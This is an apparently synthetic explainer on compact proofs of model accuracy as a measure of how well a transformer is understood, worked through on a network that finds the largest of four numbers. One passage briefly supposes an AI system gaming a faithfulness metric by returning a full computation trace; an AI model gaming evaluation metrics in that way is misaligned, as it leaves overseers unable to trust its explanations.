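# Proof length and description length as measures of how well a neural network is understood

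## Why anyone would measure an explanation by its length

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers start from the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and try to work back to an algorithm that a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The field has many methods for producing such explanations, but no agreed way to tell how much a given explanation explains.

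Suppose two researchers study the same small network, which reads four numbers and outputs the largest. One reports that the network finds the largest number and copies it to the output. The other reports that the network places all numbers on a single internal scale of size, and that a number's position on the scale determines how much weight the network gives it. Both reports fit every test the researchers have run. The second seems deeper, but it also makes more claims that could be false, and it may be slightly wrong for numbers that are close together. Which researcher has understood more of the network is therefore a matter of taste.

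Researchers who study real networks disagree in much the same way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), they have looked for the mechanism in single neurons, in "features" (directions in the network's internal activity that seem to stand for a concept) and in "circuits" (sets of components that work together), and the usual ways of extracting features do not yield a unique set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remain even after one selects for both minimality and faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems. The field also lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep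 Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that unexamined assumptions about what makes an explanation good may be steering the empirical work.

### What there is to explain

A neural network is a function that takes in one list of numbers and produces another, and its weights determine which output each input gives. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right on a set of examples, after which the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights can then work out the network's output for any input, step by step, but may still not know why the arithmetic arrives at the right answer.

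Today's language models are built on transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, while in the network that names the largest of four numbers, it is a whole number from 0 to 63. Large transformers have many layers, alternating between two kinds, but the simplest have a single layer of one kind, called attention, and their whole computation can be written in a few lines.

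1. *Embedding.* A table E gives each token a vector, here a list of 32 numbers, and a second table adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence. Call the four resulting vectors x₁ to x₄.
2. *Attention.* The network multiplies the last vector by a matrix Q to get a "query", and every vector by a matrix K to get a "key". The match between the query and each key (their dot product) is a score. A function called softmax turns the four scores into positive fractions a₁ to a₄ that add up to 1. A token with a large fraction gets much of the network's attention.
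3. *Copying.* Two further matrices, V and O, turn each token's vector into the information to pass on. The network adds up these contributions, each in proportion to its fraction, and adds the sum to the last vector.
4. *Unembedding.* A matrix U converts the result into one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's output.

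Written on one line, the computation is

logits = x₄U + a₁x₁VOU + a₂x₂VOU + a₃x₃VOU + a₄x₄VOU

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this expression separates neatly into parts. The term x₄U is a direct path from the last token to the output. The matrices Q and K determine only which tokens the network attends to, and V and O determine only what it copies from them, so the two pairs (the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit") can be studied separately. The researcher who describes a scale of size has made a claim about the QK circuit, and the researcher who describes copying has made one about the OV circuit as well.

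This network has only about 8,000 weights, while real language models have billions. Real models also add a second kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which does not decompose in this way.

### Length as a measure of pattern

Long before transformers existed, statisticians needed to rank rival explanations of data, and one way they did it was to count the symbols each explanation needed to describe the data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald explains that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it, so the more someone can shorten the description, the more regularity they have found.

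The instruction "print '01' 500 times" produces a string of 1,000 bits in which 0 and 1 alternate. It has twenty characters, or 160 bits at eight bits a character, and making the string a thousand times as long adds only three digits to the instruction. For 1,000 bits from tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be one that quotes the string in full. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

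The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Grünwald discusses two problems with using it as a measure. First, it can't be computed in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Second, it depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can dominate the measured length for a string of 1,000 bits.

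A workable substitute is the two-part code of minimum description length. One first writes down a hypothesis H about the data, then writes down the data D with the help of the hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis for which the total is smallest:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes likely take few bits. The table applies the code to the alternating string and to a string with 200 ones scattered at random among 800 zeros. Stating how many of the 1,000 bits are ones takes about ten bits.

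| String | Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D\|H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Half the bits are ones | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Alternating | 0 and 1 take turns | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 200 scattered ones | Half the bits are ones | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 200 scattered ones | A fifth of the bits are ones | 10 | 722 | 732 |
| 200 scattered ones | The string, quoted in full | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Both hypotheses about the alternating string are true. The second takes longer to state but explains far more, so its total is shorter. The hypothesis in the last row fits the data perfectly but doesn't shorten the total, because it is as long as the data. Interpretability has no such score for explanations of networks.

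One could try to apply the two-part code directly to networks, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that description length is the quantity a better explanation should reduce. The weakness is in L(H), because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, as Grünwald concedes, so the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice. For neural networks, anyone counting the bits in a set of weights must first round the weights to some precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms.

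### From shorter descriptions to less checking

The proposal measures an explanation by how much work, using it, a sceptic must do to verify what the network does. If someone understands the network, their explanation should make this less work than trying every input.

The network that takes a sequence of four numbers has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running it on all of them takes about a minute and shows exactly how often it is right, but nothing about how it gets its answers. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so a sequence of twenty has about 10³⁶, too many for any computer to run. Someone who knows how the network works might be able to sort the inputs into large groups that it treats alike and check each group once, needing fewer groups the better they understand it.

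A compact proof is the formal version of this shortcut. It proves that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value, and checking it takes far fewer steps than running the network on every input. The proof's length is the number of computing steps in the check, excluding any time spent finding the proof. Length alone would be a poor measure, since "the accuracy is at least 0%" is true of every network and takes no work to establish, so one also has to consider how close the proved bound is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of its simplicity, and observes a trade-off between the two.

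Proof length clearly resembles description length as a measure of understanding. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a talk by the group behind the idea, is subtitled "Measuring Quality of Understanding with a Compression-Based Metric". Checking the network on every input corresponds to quoting a string in full. An explanation can shorten the computation trace, the written record of every arithmetic step on every input, without making the network itself smaller.

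Jason Gross, who leads the work, came to interpretability from software verification, where he was on a team that proved the correctness of encryption code for the web. In his February 2024 slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, he argued that existing tests of explanations measured only faithfulness. Such tests typically overwrite some of the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour stays the same. His counterexample was the explanation "I ran the model", meaning a full trace of the computation on every relevant input, which is perfectly faithful but useless for many purposes. He thought that this explanation was too long, and that nobody had a measure of how much mechanistic detail an explanation contains. He had in mind a time when AI systems produce the explanations, and a system whose only goal is a high faithfulness score can simply return the trace.

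The full proposal appeared in June 2024, when Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Guarantees for Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick out the largest number in a sequence. They presented a version at the NeurIPS conference later that year as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the approach is now known by that title. The Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, funded the project, and Gross and colleagues thank Paul Christiano for its initial support. The Center was interested because its own agenda, as its executive director describes it in *Returning to ARC*, is to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment.

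Gross told the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks, using interpretability as a means, and then "sort of morphed" into a way of measuring interpretability. He explained that proofs about networks are very hard to get, but trying to write them had already taught the group something about explanations, such as which parts of a network are hardest to summarise.

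Later work has supported the first half of that. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs without handcrafting each one, using a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. The resulting bounds are informative for individual layers but vacuous for the model as a whole, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful about it. This would count as a failure so far for anyone who wanted to certify that large models behave well. It is less damaging if the proofs are used to grade explanations, because a bad grade may be correct. The paper accordingly treats the errors in the proof as a measure of what its explanation leaves out.

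That reading assumes that a person who understands more of a network can write a shorter proof about it, or prove a tighter bound at the same length. Experiments on small networks can test this assumption. Even if it holds there, length may not be a fair measure of explanation in general, since a proof might be long for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone understands the network.

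## How an explanation becomes a proof with a length

To test whether someone who understands more of a network can prove more about it in fewer steps, one has to settle what to prove and how to count the steps. Gross and colleagues always prove a statement of the same form:

average score of the network over the inputs in D ≥ b

Here D is the probability distribution over inputs, and b is the minimum that the proof guarantees. The score can be any measure of how good an output is. In the experiments, an output scores 1 if it is the largest number in the sequence and 0 otherwise, and every sequence is equally likely, so the average score is the accuracy.

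Most earlier work on verifying neural networks proved something narrower, such as that small changes to a given input will not change the answer. A bound on the average covers every input, including those nobody has thought to test. But a guarantee of 99% does not identify the inputs in the other 1%, which matters to anyone worried about rare disasters. When Filan raised this, Gross replied that the input distribution is easy to change. His proofs sort the inputs into cases, bound the score in each case, and then combine the cases according to how often they occur. Giving the dangerous cases more weight changes only the last step, although the bound may get much worse.

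### A program and a guarantee about it

Each proof has two parts, C and Q. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true average score, whatever the weights are:

for every network M′ of this design, C(M′) ≤ average score of M′

To prove a lower bound on a particular network's accuracy, one runs C on its weights and keeps the computation trace. If the trace shows that C returned 0.95, the network's accuracy is at least 95%, because by Q, whatever C returns is a valid lower bound.

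Brute force fits this template too. C runs the network on every sequence, compares each output with the largest number in the sequence, and returns the fraction that match. Q is a single line, because the number C returns is the accuracy by definition. C is only a few lines long, but for the four-number network its trace contains all 16,777,216 runs.

The whole proof consists of Q and the trace of C. Gross and colleagues don't count Q, since any reasonable Q is much shorter than even the list of the network's weights, so the proof's length is roughly the running time of C. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later studied networks that learn to combine two permutations into one. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, they point out that the same method can turn the trace of any program like C into a formal proof whose length is proportional to the program's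 running time.

Q has to hold for every network, so the hard work can't be moved into Q, where it wouldn't count toward the proof's length. Q can contain general mathematics, such as the fact that an average is never larger than its largest term, but no facts about the network under study. C has to extract those facts from the weights, which takes steps. Because Q is general, Gross and colleagues had to write it only once for each proof strategy and could then run C on each of their 151 networks.

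They wrote C in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and Q with pen and paper. Q could also be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Gross told Filan that the proofs would need to be machine-checkable if AI systems were to produce them.

The two parts use different arithmetic. Q is about exact real numbers, but a computer runs C in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits (here usually 32) and rounds after each operation, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. A complete proof would also have to show that rounding changes C's result by less than some small amount ε, and the network's average score by less than some small amount ε′. The guaranteed score would then be b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can do this but leave it to future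 work, and Wu and colleagues also set rounding aside. The omission probably matters little for comparing explanations, since the bounds often differ by many percentage points, but the published bounds are not yet fully proved for the networks as a computer runs them.

### Counting the steps

Gross and colleagues report how fast the running time of C grows and how many operations C needs for a network of a given size.

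The growth rate depends on the size of the vocabulary (v), the length of the sequence (k) and the length of the network's internal vectors (d). Brute force has to try vᵏ sequences, and the work for each is proportional to v × k × d, so the total grows as vᵏ⁺¹ × k × d. For a sequence of four numbers, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the work by about 32. Lengthening the sequence increases the work much more. For twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A growth rate ignores constant factors, so it cannot distinguish between two proofs when one takes ten times as long as the other at every size.

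For that, they count floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications. Brute force on the four-number network takes about 2⁴⁷ of them, or 140 trillion. To get such counts, they run their code on "phantom" arrays, which store their shape but no numbers, and count the operations that real arrays of that shape would need. Wu and colleagues simply measure how long the program takes to run.

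Neither count includes the work of finding the proof. For example, one operation in C is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from most to least important. Finding the pieces takes some work, but checking them only requires multiplying them back together, comparing the result with the original matrix, and confirming that their directions are at right angles to each other. Gross and colleagues count only the check when they measure C.

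They treat the time people spend studying a network the same way, because the measure is supposed to capture what someone understands once the study is over. A person who took a year to work out an algorithm may understand it as well as one who took a day. Gross applies this to automated methods too. One of his later projects uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to redescribe the first network's activity across all its layers in terms of a few active features at a time. He does not count the time needed to train the crosscoder or to encode the whole dataset with it, even though the encoding requires running the original network on every data point. But the encoded dataset becomes part of the proof, and the checker has to read it, so a long encoding still makes the proof long.

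Proofs that are quick to check can take a great deal of work to write. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the difficulty of writing these proofs, which earlier researchers wrote by hand, as the main bottleneck in applying the method to larger models. The score does not include this work. A network could have a short proof that nobody has found, in which case its current score would reflect the limits of the search.

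The number of steps also depends on the rules of the proof system, since some systems allow a proof of a few lines that takes hours to check. In Martin-Löf type theory, which underlies several proof assistants, the checker computes the values of two expressions itself and accepts that they are equal if the values match. The brute-force theorem would then have a very short proof, essentially "compute both sides and compare". The checker would still have to run the network on all 16,777,216 sequences, but the written proof would include none of that work, so its short length would make brute force look like deep understanding.

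Gross and colleagues therefore allow only systems in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. They give as examples ZFC, the standard set theory for most mathematics, and the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A proof in Martin-Löf type theory is acceptable if one measures the length of the record of the checker's steps instead of the written proof. Before he worked on neural networks, Gross wrote his doctoral thesis on the speed of proof assistants, and he told Filan that one proof in it would have taken more than 4,000 millennia to check.

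### What one can prove without understanding anything

Gross and colleagues measure the tightness of a bound by dividing it by the true accuracy. Their 151 networks are right 99.92% of the time on average. For a network with that accuracy, a proof that guarantees at least 95% has a tightness of about 0.951. A tightness of 1 means the bound equals the true accuracy.

Between the empty proof, which guarantees 0% for no work, and brute force, one can run the network on only some of the inputs and count all the others as wrong. For a network with an accuracy of 99.92%, this gives:

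| Sequences run | Share of the brute-force work | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.000006% | 0.000006% |
| 8,388,608 | 50% | 50% |
| about 15.9 million | 95% | 95% |
| about 16.76 million | 99.92% | 99.92% |
| 16,777,216 | 100% | 99.92% |

The guarantee grows in proportion to the number of runs in the proof because the proof can leave out the sequences that the network gets wrong. The obvious way to find those sequences is to run the network on everything, but this search doesn't count toward the proof's length. Once the proof covers every sequence that the network gets right, further runs don't strengthen the guarantee.

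On a graph of bound against length, these proofs form a straight line from the empty proof up to the true accuracy. A guarantee of 95% on this line takes 95% of the brute-force work. Gross calls the line the baseline of no understanding and hypothesizes that an explanation of the network should make it possible to beat it, with a better bound for the same work or the same bound for less. The proofs that Gross and colleagues built for the four-number network do far better than this baseline.

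The line is fairly easy to beat, though, so a proof just above it is weak evidence of insight. Many sequences share parts of their computation. For example, the key for the number 17 in second place is the same whatever the other numbers are. A program that computes such values once and stores them would do less arithmetic than the line represents and still give the exact accuracy. Writing that program requires knowing how the network's layers fit together, but nothing about what the network learned in training.

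The baseline also includes only methods that give certainty, which excludes random sampling. Running the network on a few thousand random sequences would take very little computation and give a good estimate of its accuracy, but an unlucky sample could make that estimate misleading.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

To get well above the line, a proof has to cover inputs on which nobody runs the network. An explanation can help by showing that many inputs are alike in the ways that matter. But explanations of real networks are rarely exact, and the proof has to account for whatever they leave out.

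The usual tests of faithfulness ablate the parts of a network that the explanation treats as unimportant, which means overwriting them, for instance with zeros. Gross and colleagues did this with the part of the attention score that depends on a number's place in the sequence. Setting it to zero changed the average accuracy of their networks from 99.92% to 99.93%, which suggests that the networks barely use order. However, the 99.93% is the accuracy of the altered networks, so it does not strictly guarantee anything about the originals.

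A proof needs what Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. This replaces the values of the ablated part of the network with the ones that would hurt performance most, rather than with zeros, choosing from all the values that part can take on any input. If the answer is still right, it must also be right with the real values, which cannot be worse.

Suppose the explanation is "the order of the first three numbers doesn't matter". If we group the sequences that differ only in this order, the 16,777,216 sequences fall into 2,928,640 groups. C could run the network on one sequence from each group, which is nearly six times less work than running it on all of them. But it cannot assume the others give the same result, because order might matter slightly. C first has to calculate from the weights the most that reordering could shift one logit relative to another. Say this is 2. If the right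 answer leads by 5 in the sequence that C runs, it must lead by at least 3 in every other order, so C counts the whole group as right. If it leads by only 1, C counts the whole group as wrong, even though the network may get every sequence in it right. Such mistakes can only make the bound too low.

How much a worst-case assumption weakens the bound depends on what the assumption is about. The attention fractions add up to 1, so what the network copies to its output is a weighted average, which never exceeds its largest term. Some of what the network copies depends only on the positions of the numbers. For this part, Gross and colleagues assume that all the attention goes to the worst position, which weakens the bound only a little because these contributions are small everywhere. If they apply the same worst-case reasoning to the numbers themselves, the bound falls to 0%, because in the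 worst case the network gives no attention to the largest number and gets the answer wrong. To avoid this, the proof has to use the fact that the weights make some distributions of attention impossible.

Finding the worst case can take a lot of work, and searching every input would be brute force again. Gross and colleagues therefore do most of the search in advance, in Q. They prove that for a whole class of inputs the worst case must be one of a few candidates, so C only has to test those with the actual weights. No sequence can produce some of these candidates. For example, one kind combines the copying effect of a single position, as if it had all the attention, with the effects of numbers among which the attention is spread normally. Including it is still safe, because an extra case can only lower the bound, and it makes the argument simpler and the check faster.

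### What happens when the explanation is false

In these proofs the explanation has no separate existence. It guides the person who designs C, who decides, for instance, to group sequences by their largest number. Wu and colleagues make it a separate object. Their program, which they call a verifier, receives the network's weights θ and the explanation written out as a string of symbols π, and returns a number V(θ, π). It has to obey one rule, known as soundness:

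V(θ, π) ≤ true accuracy, for every possible string π

The bound must hold even if the explanation is false or nonsense. A verifier that always returns 0 meets this requirement, and so does one that runs the network on every input. Both ignore the explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that a verifier without information about the network cannot be expected to do better than these two.

Without the soundness requirement, the best explanation of any network would be a statement of its accuracy. The string "this network is right 99.92% of the time" is very short, and a verifier that accepted it without checking could return 0.9992 at once, with a tightness of 1 and hardly any computation. But that verifier would be unsound, because given the same string it would also return 0.9992 for a network that is never right. A sound verifier can use the string only as a hint and has to confirm whatever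 it relies on. A bare statement of the accuracy doesn't help with that confirmation, so the verifier would still have to run the network on all the inputs.

A useful hint gives the verifier something that is easier to confirm than the accuracy itself. Wu and colleagues build theirs around an idealised network:

1. From the string, the verifier constructs a network that follows the explanation exactly.
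2. It calculates a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds every other.
3. It calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get these right as well.

If the margin on an input is 10 and the difference is at most 3, the right answer's score is still highest by at least 7 in the real network. The procedure saves time only if the idealised network is so regular that its margins can be calculated quickly, and there is also a quick way to bound the difference. Otherwise steps 2 and 3 each take as long as brute force.

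An explanation can fail this test in two ways. It may describe an algorithm that does not solve the task, in which case the idealised network has no margin. Or it may describe a good algorithm that the real network does not use, in which case the difference in step 3 exceeds the margin and the bound drops towards 0%. A description of what the network achieves, such as "it finds the largest number", does not help here even if it is true. The idealised network would be perfect, but the description contains nothing about the weights that would help to show that the real network is close to it.

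A sound proof can give a poor bound even when the explanation behind it is good. Wu and colleagues concede that turning an informal explanation into a verifier is itself an informal step, in which someone may assume a harsher worst case than necessary. They therefore regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound as only weak evidence against it.

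## Finding the largest number: how each insight shortens the proof

Gross and colleagues wanted the simplest setting for testing whether reasoning about a network can take less work than running it on every input. They chose a task they call Max-of-K, naming the largest of K numbers, and mostly used K = 4. For K = 4, they trained 151 one-layer, attention-only transformers (vectors of length 32, vocabulary of 64) that differ only in their random seed. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences, in under an hour on an ordinary processor.

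The group then wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy and ran each on every network. One strategy is brute force. Another is "cubic", meaning that its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The other 100 are "sub-cubic", meaning that their computation grows more slowly. The shorter proofs rely on facts about how the network works.

### Attend to the largest number and copy it

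Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network with standard tools and then checked their description against the other 150.

The QK circuit, which directs the network's attention, reduces to a 64-by-64 table of scores. Each row stands for a possible last number in the sequence, from which the network attends, and each column stands for a number it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so the last number has little influence on where the attention goes. Along each row, the score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e^1.24 is about 3.4, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

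Attention rises quickly with the size of the number. In the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, the 62 gets several hundred billion times as much attention as the 40. Another number gets a substantial share only if it is close to the largest. If 30 and 29 are the two largest numbers and the others are far smaller, 30 gets about 77% of the attention and 29 gets 23%. If the two largest are 30 and 27, the split is 98% to 2%.

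The OV circuit, which determines what the network copies, is also a 64-by-64 table. Each row represents a number the network attends to, and each column represents a possible answer. In nearly every row, the largest entry is in the column for the same number, and it exceeds the average of the others by about 22, so attending to a number raises its logit far above the rest. The copying breaks down for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small. For the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, Gross shows a network that gives 62 a logit of 32.6, compared with 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

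The rest of the computation contributes little. The order of the numbers barely changes the attention scores. The direct path from the last number to the output changes a typical logit by only about 2.5, and mostly just slightly favors large answers, whatever the last number is. This makes sense because the largest of four random numbers is usually large.

### Only one number needs the attention

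Brute force, at about 2⁴⁷ operations, uses none of this.

Gross told Filan that he looked for shorter proofs by first setting a limit on length, such as the cube of the vocabulary size. He then went through the network part by part and asked which differences between inputs he most needed to keep within that limit. A proof of cubic length can distinguish inputs by three numbers, such as the largest number, the last number and one smaller number. Every possible largest number has its own cases because the network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input format relates 41 to 42.

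A sequence of four can contain two or three different smaller numbers, though, so the proof needs a reason to look at only one of them at a time. The reason is a property of weighted averages that Gross and colleagues call convexity. Take one particular wrong answer. Each number in the sequence has a weight w, which is e to the power of its attention score, and a push p, which is how far copying that number would raise the wrong answer's logit above the right one's. The total push is

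(p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

If we ignore the small effects of position and the direct path, the right answer stays ahead as long as this total is negative. Suppose the largest number and the last number together contribute −240 to the numerator and 12 to the denominator. Each of the other two places holds either a number x, with weight 1 and push 10, or a number y, with weight 3 and push 4.

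| The other two places | Top of the fraction | Bottom | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | −220 | 14 | −15.7 |
| y and y | −216 | 18 | −12.0 |
| x and y | −218 | 16 | −13.6 |

The numerator and denominator for the mixed sequence both lie halfway between those for the two unmixed sequences, so its fraction must lie between the other two fractions. A sequence with both x and y is therefore never worse than the worse of the two unmixed sequences, and if the network gets both of those right, it must get the mixed one right too. If some positions in the sequence receive more attention than others, the numerator and denominator lie somewhere between the unmixed values instead of halfway, and the conclusion still holds.

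So it is enough to test "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Ignoring order, there are 178,816 of these, compared with 16,777,216 sequences in all. Order adds little work because the worst arrangement always puts the copies of the largest number in the positions that get either the most attention or the least, and the program tries both.

The last step is to count the ordinary sequences whose correctness follows from the tests on pure ones. For example, some sequences end in 20 and have a single 50 as their largest number. The 50 can be in any of three places, and the other two places can each hold any number from 0 to 49, which makes 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences. To cover all 7,500, the program tests only 50 pure sequences, each with two copies of the same smaller number. If 47, 48 and 49 fail and the other 47 numbers pass, the proof can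 count every sequence whose two smaller numbers both passed, which is 3 × 47² = 6,627.

The cubic proof needs about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The networks' true accuracy is 99.92%, so the proof counts many sequences as wrong that the networks get right. In the example, 49, 3, 50, 20 is one of the 873 sequences that count as wrong. The network may well get it right, since it contains only one 49, but it counts as wrong because the pure sequence 49, 49, 50, 20 failed. The program also saves time by letting each number in the sequence raise the score of a different wrong answer, then adding the increases as if they all went to the same one, which overstates the harm any real sequence does.

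The drop from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ overstates how much the insight shortens the proof. The cubic program computes the attention and copying tables once and then looks values up, whereas brute force runs the whole network for every sequence. By a rough count, a program that stored the tables but still checked all 16,777,216 sequences would need about 600 operations for each, or 2³³ in total, and would return the exact accuracy. Writing that program requires knowing only the network's general layout. The cubic proof is about 300 times shorter than that program, but its bound is 4.6 percentage points below the exact accuracy.

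The theorem behind it holds for any network of this design, trained or not. The researchers used what they knew about these particular networks to decide which cases to separate and which worst cases would do little harm. In the Topos Institute talk, the group summarized this knowledge in one line, that there is a single number the network should attend to.

### Pooling the small numbers

A sub-cubic proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs keep track of the largest number and the last number but don't distinguish between the smaller ones. This works because attention falls off steeply.

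Gross and colleagues worked out the margins for the network they had studied most closely. When it attends only to the largest number, the right answer usually leads by at least 7. If it attended only to a smaller number, the worst wrong answer would typically gain about 43. But a number one below the largest gets less than a third as much attention, which cuts the gain to about 13, still enough to overturn a lead of 7. For a number three below the largest, the gain is at most about 1.1, and for a number four below, about 0.3. Once the gap is wide enough, it hardly matters which small number is present, so the proof can safely assume the worst one.

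The proof therefore includes a list of gaps, one for each combination of the largest number, the last number and the count of smaller numbers. If the gap is 3 and the largest number is 50, the program pools the numbers from 0 to 47. It constructs a composite that attracts as much attention as the most distracting number in the pool and favors a wrong answer as strongly as the most harmful one. If the right answer wins against the composite, it wins against every number in the pool. The program counts sequences that contain 48 or 49 as wrong.

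Finding good gaps takes a slow search, which in its simplest form is slower than brute force. As with other proof search, this doesn't count towards the proof's length, because the proof only has to include the list of gaps and check it. A badly chosen gap can't make the bound false. A gap that is too small makes the composite too harmful, so the case fails, while one that is too large makes the proof throw away sequences it could have kept. Most gaps lie between 1 and 5, and Gross and colleagues put the share of sequences lost to them at about 6.9%. They sketch a way to recover some of these by keeping more detailed tables for numbers close to the largest, but did not implement it.

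Pooling leaves 6,301 cases, but the proof is still long if the work on each case involves a third number. For instance, the direct path depends on the last number and the answer, while copying depends on the largest number and the answer, so adding the two for every combination takes 64³ = 262,144 additions. The sub-cubic proofs avoid this by finding the worst case for the direct path separately, over all possible last numbers, and adding that to the copying term. Each part takes only a few thousand steps, but the worst last number for the direct path may not be the one in the sequence.

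The best proofs of this kind need about 2²¹ (two million) operations and guarantee 70.2%. They are sixteen times shorter than the cubic proof but lose another 25 percentage points. In the Topos Institute talk, the researchers summed up the insight as attention dominating copying. Relying on this insight weakens the guarantee because the proofs consider a composite number that both attracts the most attention and would do the most harm if copied. In the real network, these are usually two different numbers, but keeping track of both properties together would exceed the budget.

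### Taking averages before worst cases

The figure of 70.2% depends on a small piece of algebra called the "mean+diff" trick. Without it, the same proofs guarantee only 34.9%.

The trick deals with the loss from finding worst cases separately. Suppose there are only two wrong answers, A and B, and two possible last numbers. The made-up values below are the right answer's lead over each wrong answer, so a positive value means the right answer scores higher than that wrong answer.

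| Contribution to the lead | Over A | Over B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, if the last number is 10 | 4 | −3 |
| Direct path, if the last number is 20 | 5 | −3 |
| Direct path, average | 4.5 | −3 |
| Copying, in the worst case | 2 | 7 |

The smallest possible lead is −3 + 7 = 4, over answer B. The lead over answer A is at least 4 + 2 = 6. If we find the worst case for the direct path and for copying separately, we get −3 + 2 = −1. We then have to count the sequence as wrong in the proof, even though the −3 applies only to answer B and the 2 only to answer A.

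The mean+diff trick first adds the direct path's average to the copying term, separately for each answer. This gives 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 for A and −3 + 7 = 4 for B, so the smallest sum is 4. It then subtracts the furthest that the direct path ever falls below its average, which here is 0.5. The result is 3.5, close to the true value of 4 and safely below it. In general, if f depends on x and y, g depends on y and z, and f̄(y) is the average of f over x, then

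min (f + g) ≥ min (f̄ + g) + min (f − f̄)

No step on the right-hand side involves all three variables at once, so the calculation stays within the budget.

This inequality holds for any numbers, but it is useful only if f hardly depends on x. That is true in these networks, because the direct path has much the same effect whatever the last number is. If the effect varied a lot, the correction at the end would be large, and the result could be worse than taking the worst cases separately. The trick doubles the guarantee and leaves the operation count at about 2²¹. Of all the steps, it is the clearest example of a fact about the network improving a bound without lengthening the proof.

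### One scale of size

The sub-cubic proofs still compute the full tables for attention, copying and the direct path. Each table requires multiplying matrices, and the work grows as v² × d, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the vector length. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid computing the full tables.

The first piece of the attention table's singular value decomposition is about 600 times as strong as the second, so it approximates the table well on its own. Each piece is a "rank-one" table, in which every entry is the product of one value for its row and one value for its column, so writing it down takes 64 + 64 values instead of 64 × 64. In the first piece, the row values are almost all the same, and the column values rise steadily with the number. This is the single internal scale of size that our second imaginary researcher reported.

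Gross and colleagues remark that until this step their proofs contain very little about what the network is doing. The earlier proofs rely on facts like "this part varies less than that part", or at most on the network attending to the largest number while everything else is noise. The proofs use something one could plausibly call the mechanism of attention only once the budget is tighter. Even then, the proof doesn't need the column values to rise steadily, because the program looks up whatever they are. Gross and colleagues point out that one shouldn't expect an automated search for short proofs to report this regularity, since using it doesn't make the proof shorter. Many people would still consider it central to the explanation.

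The remaining pieces of the table are weak but not zero, so the proof has to bound how far they can shift the score of one number relative to another. In the network that the group studied most closely, the shift is at most 1.85, in units in which moving up to the next number adds about 7. But calculating this exactly requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the computation the step is meant to avoid.

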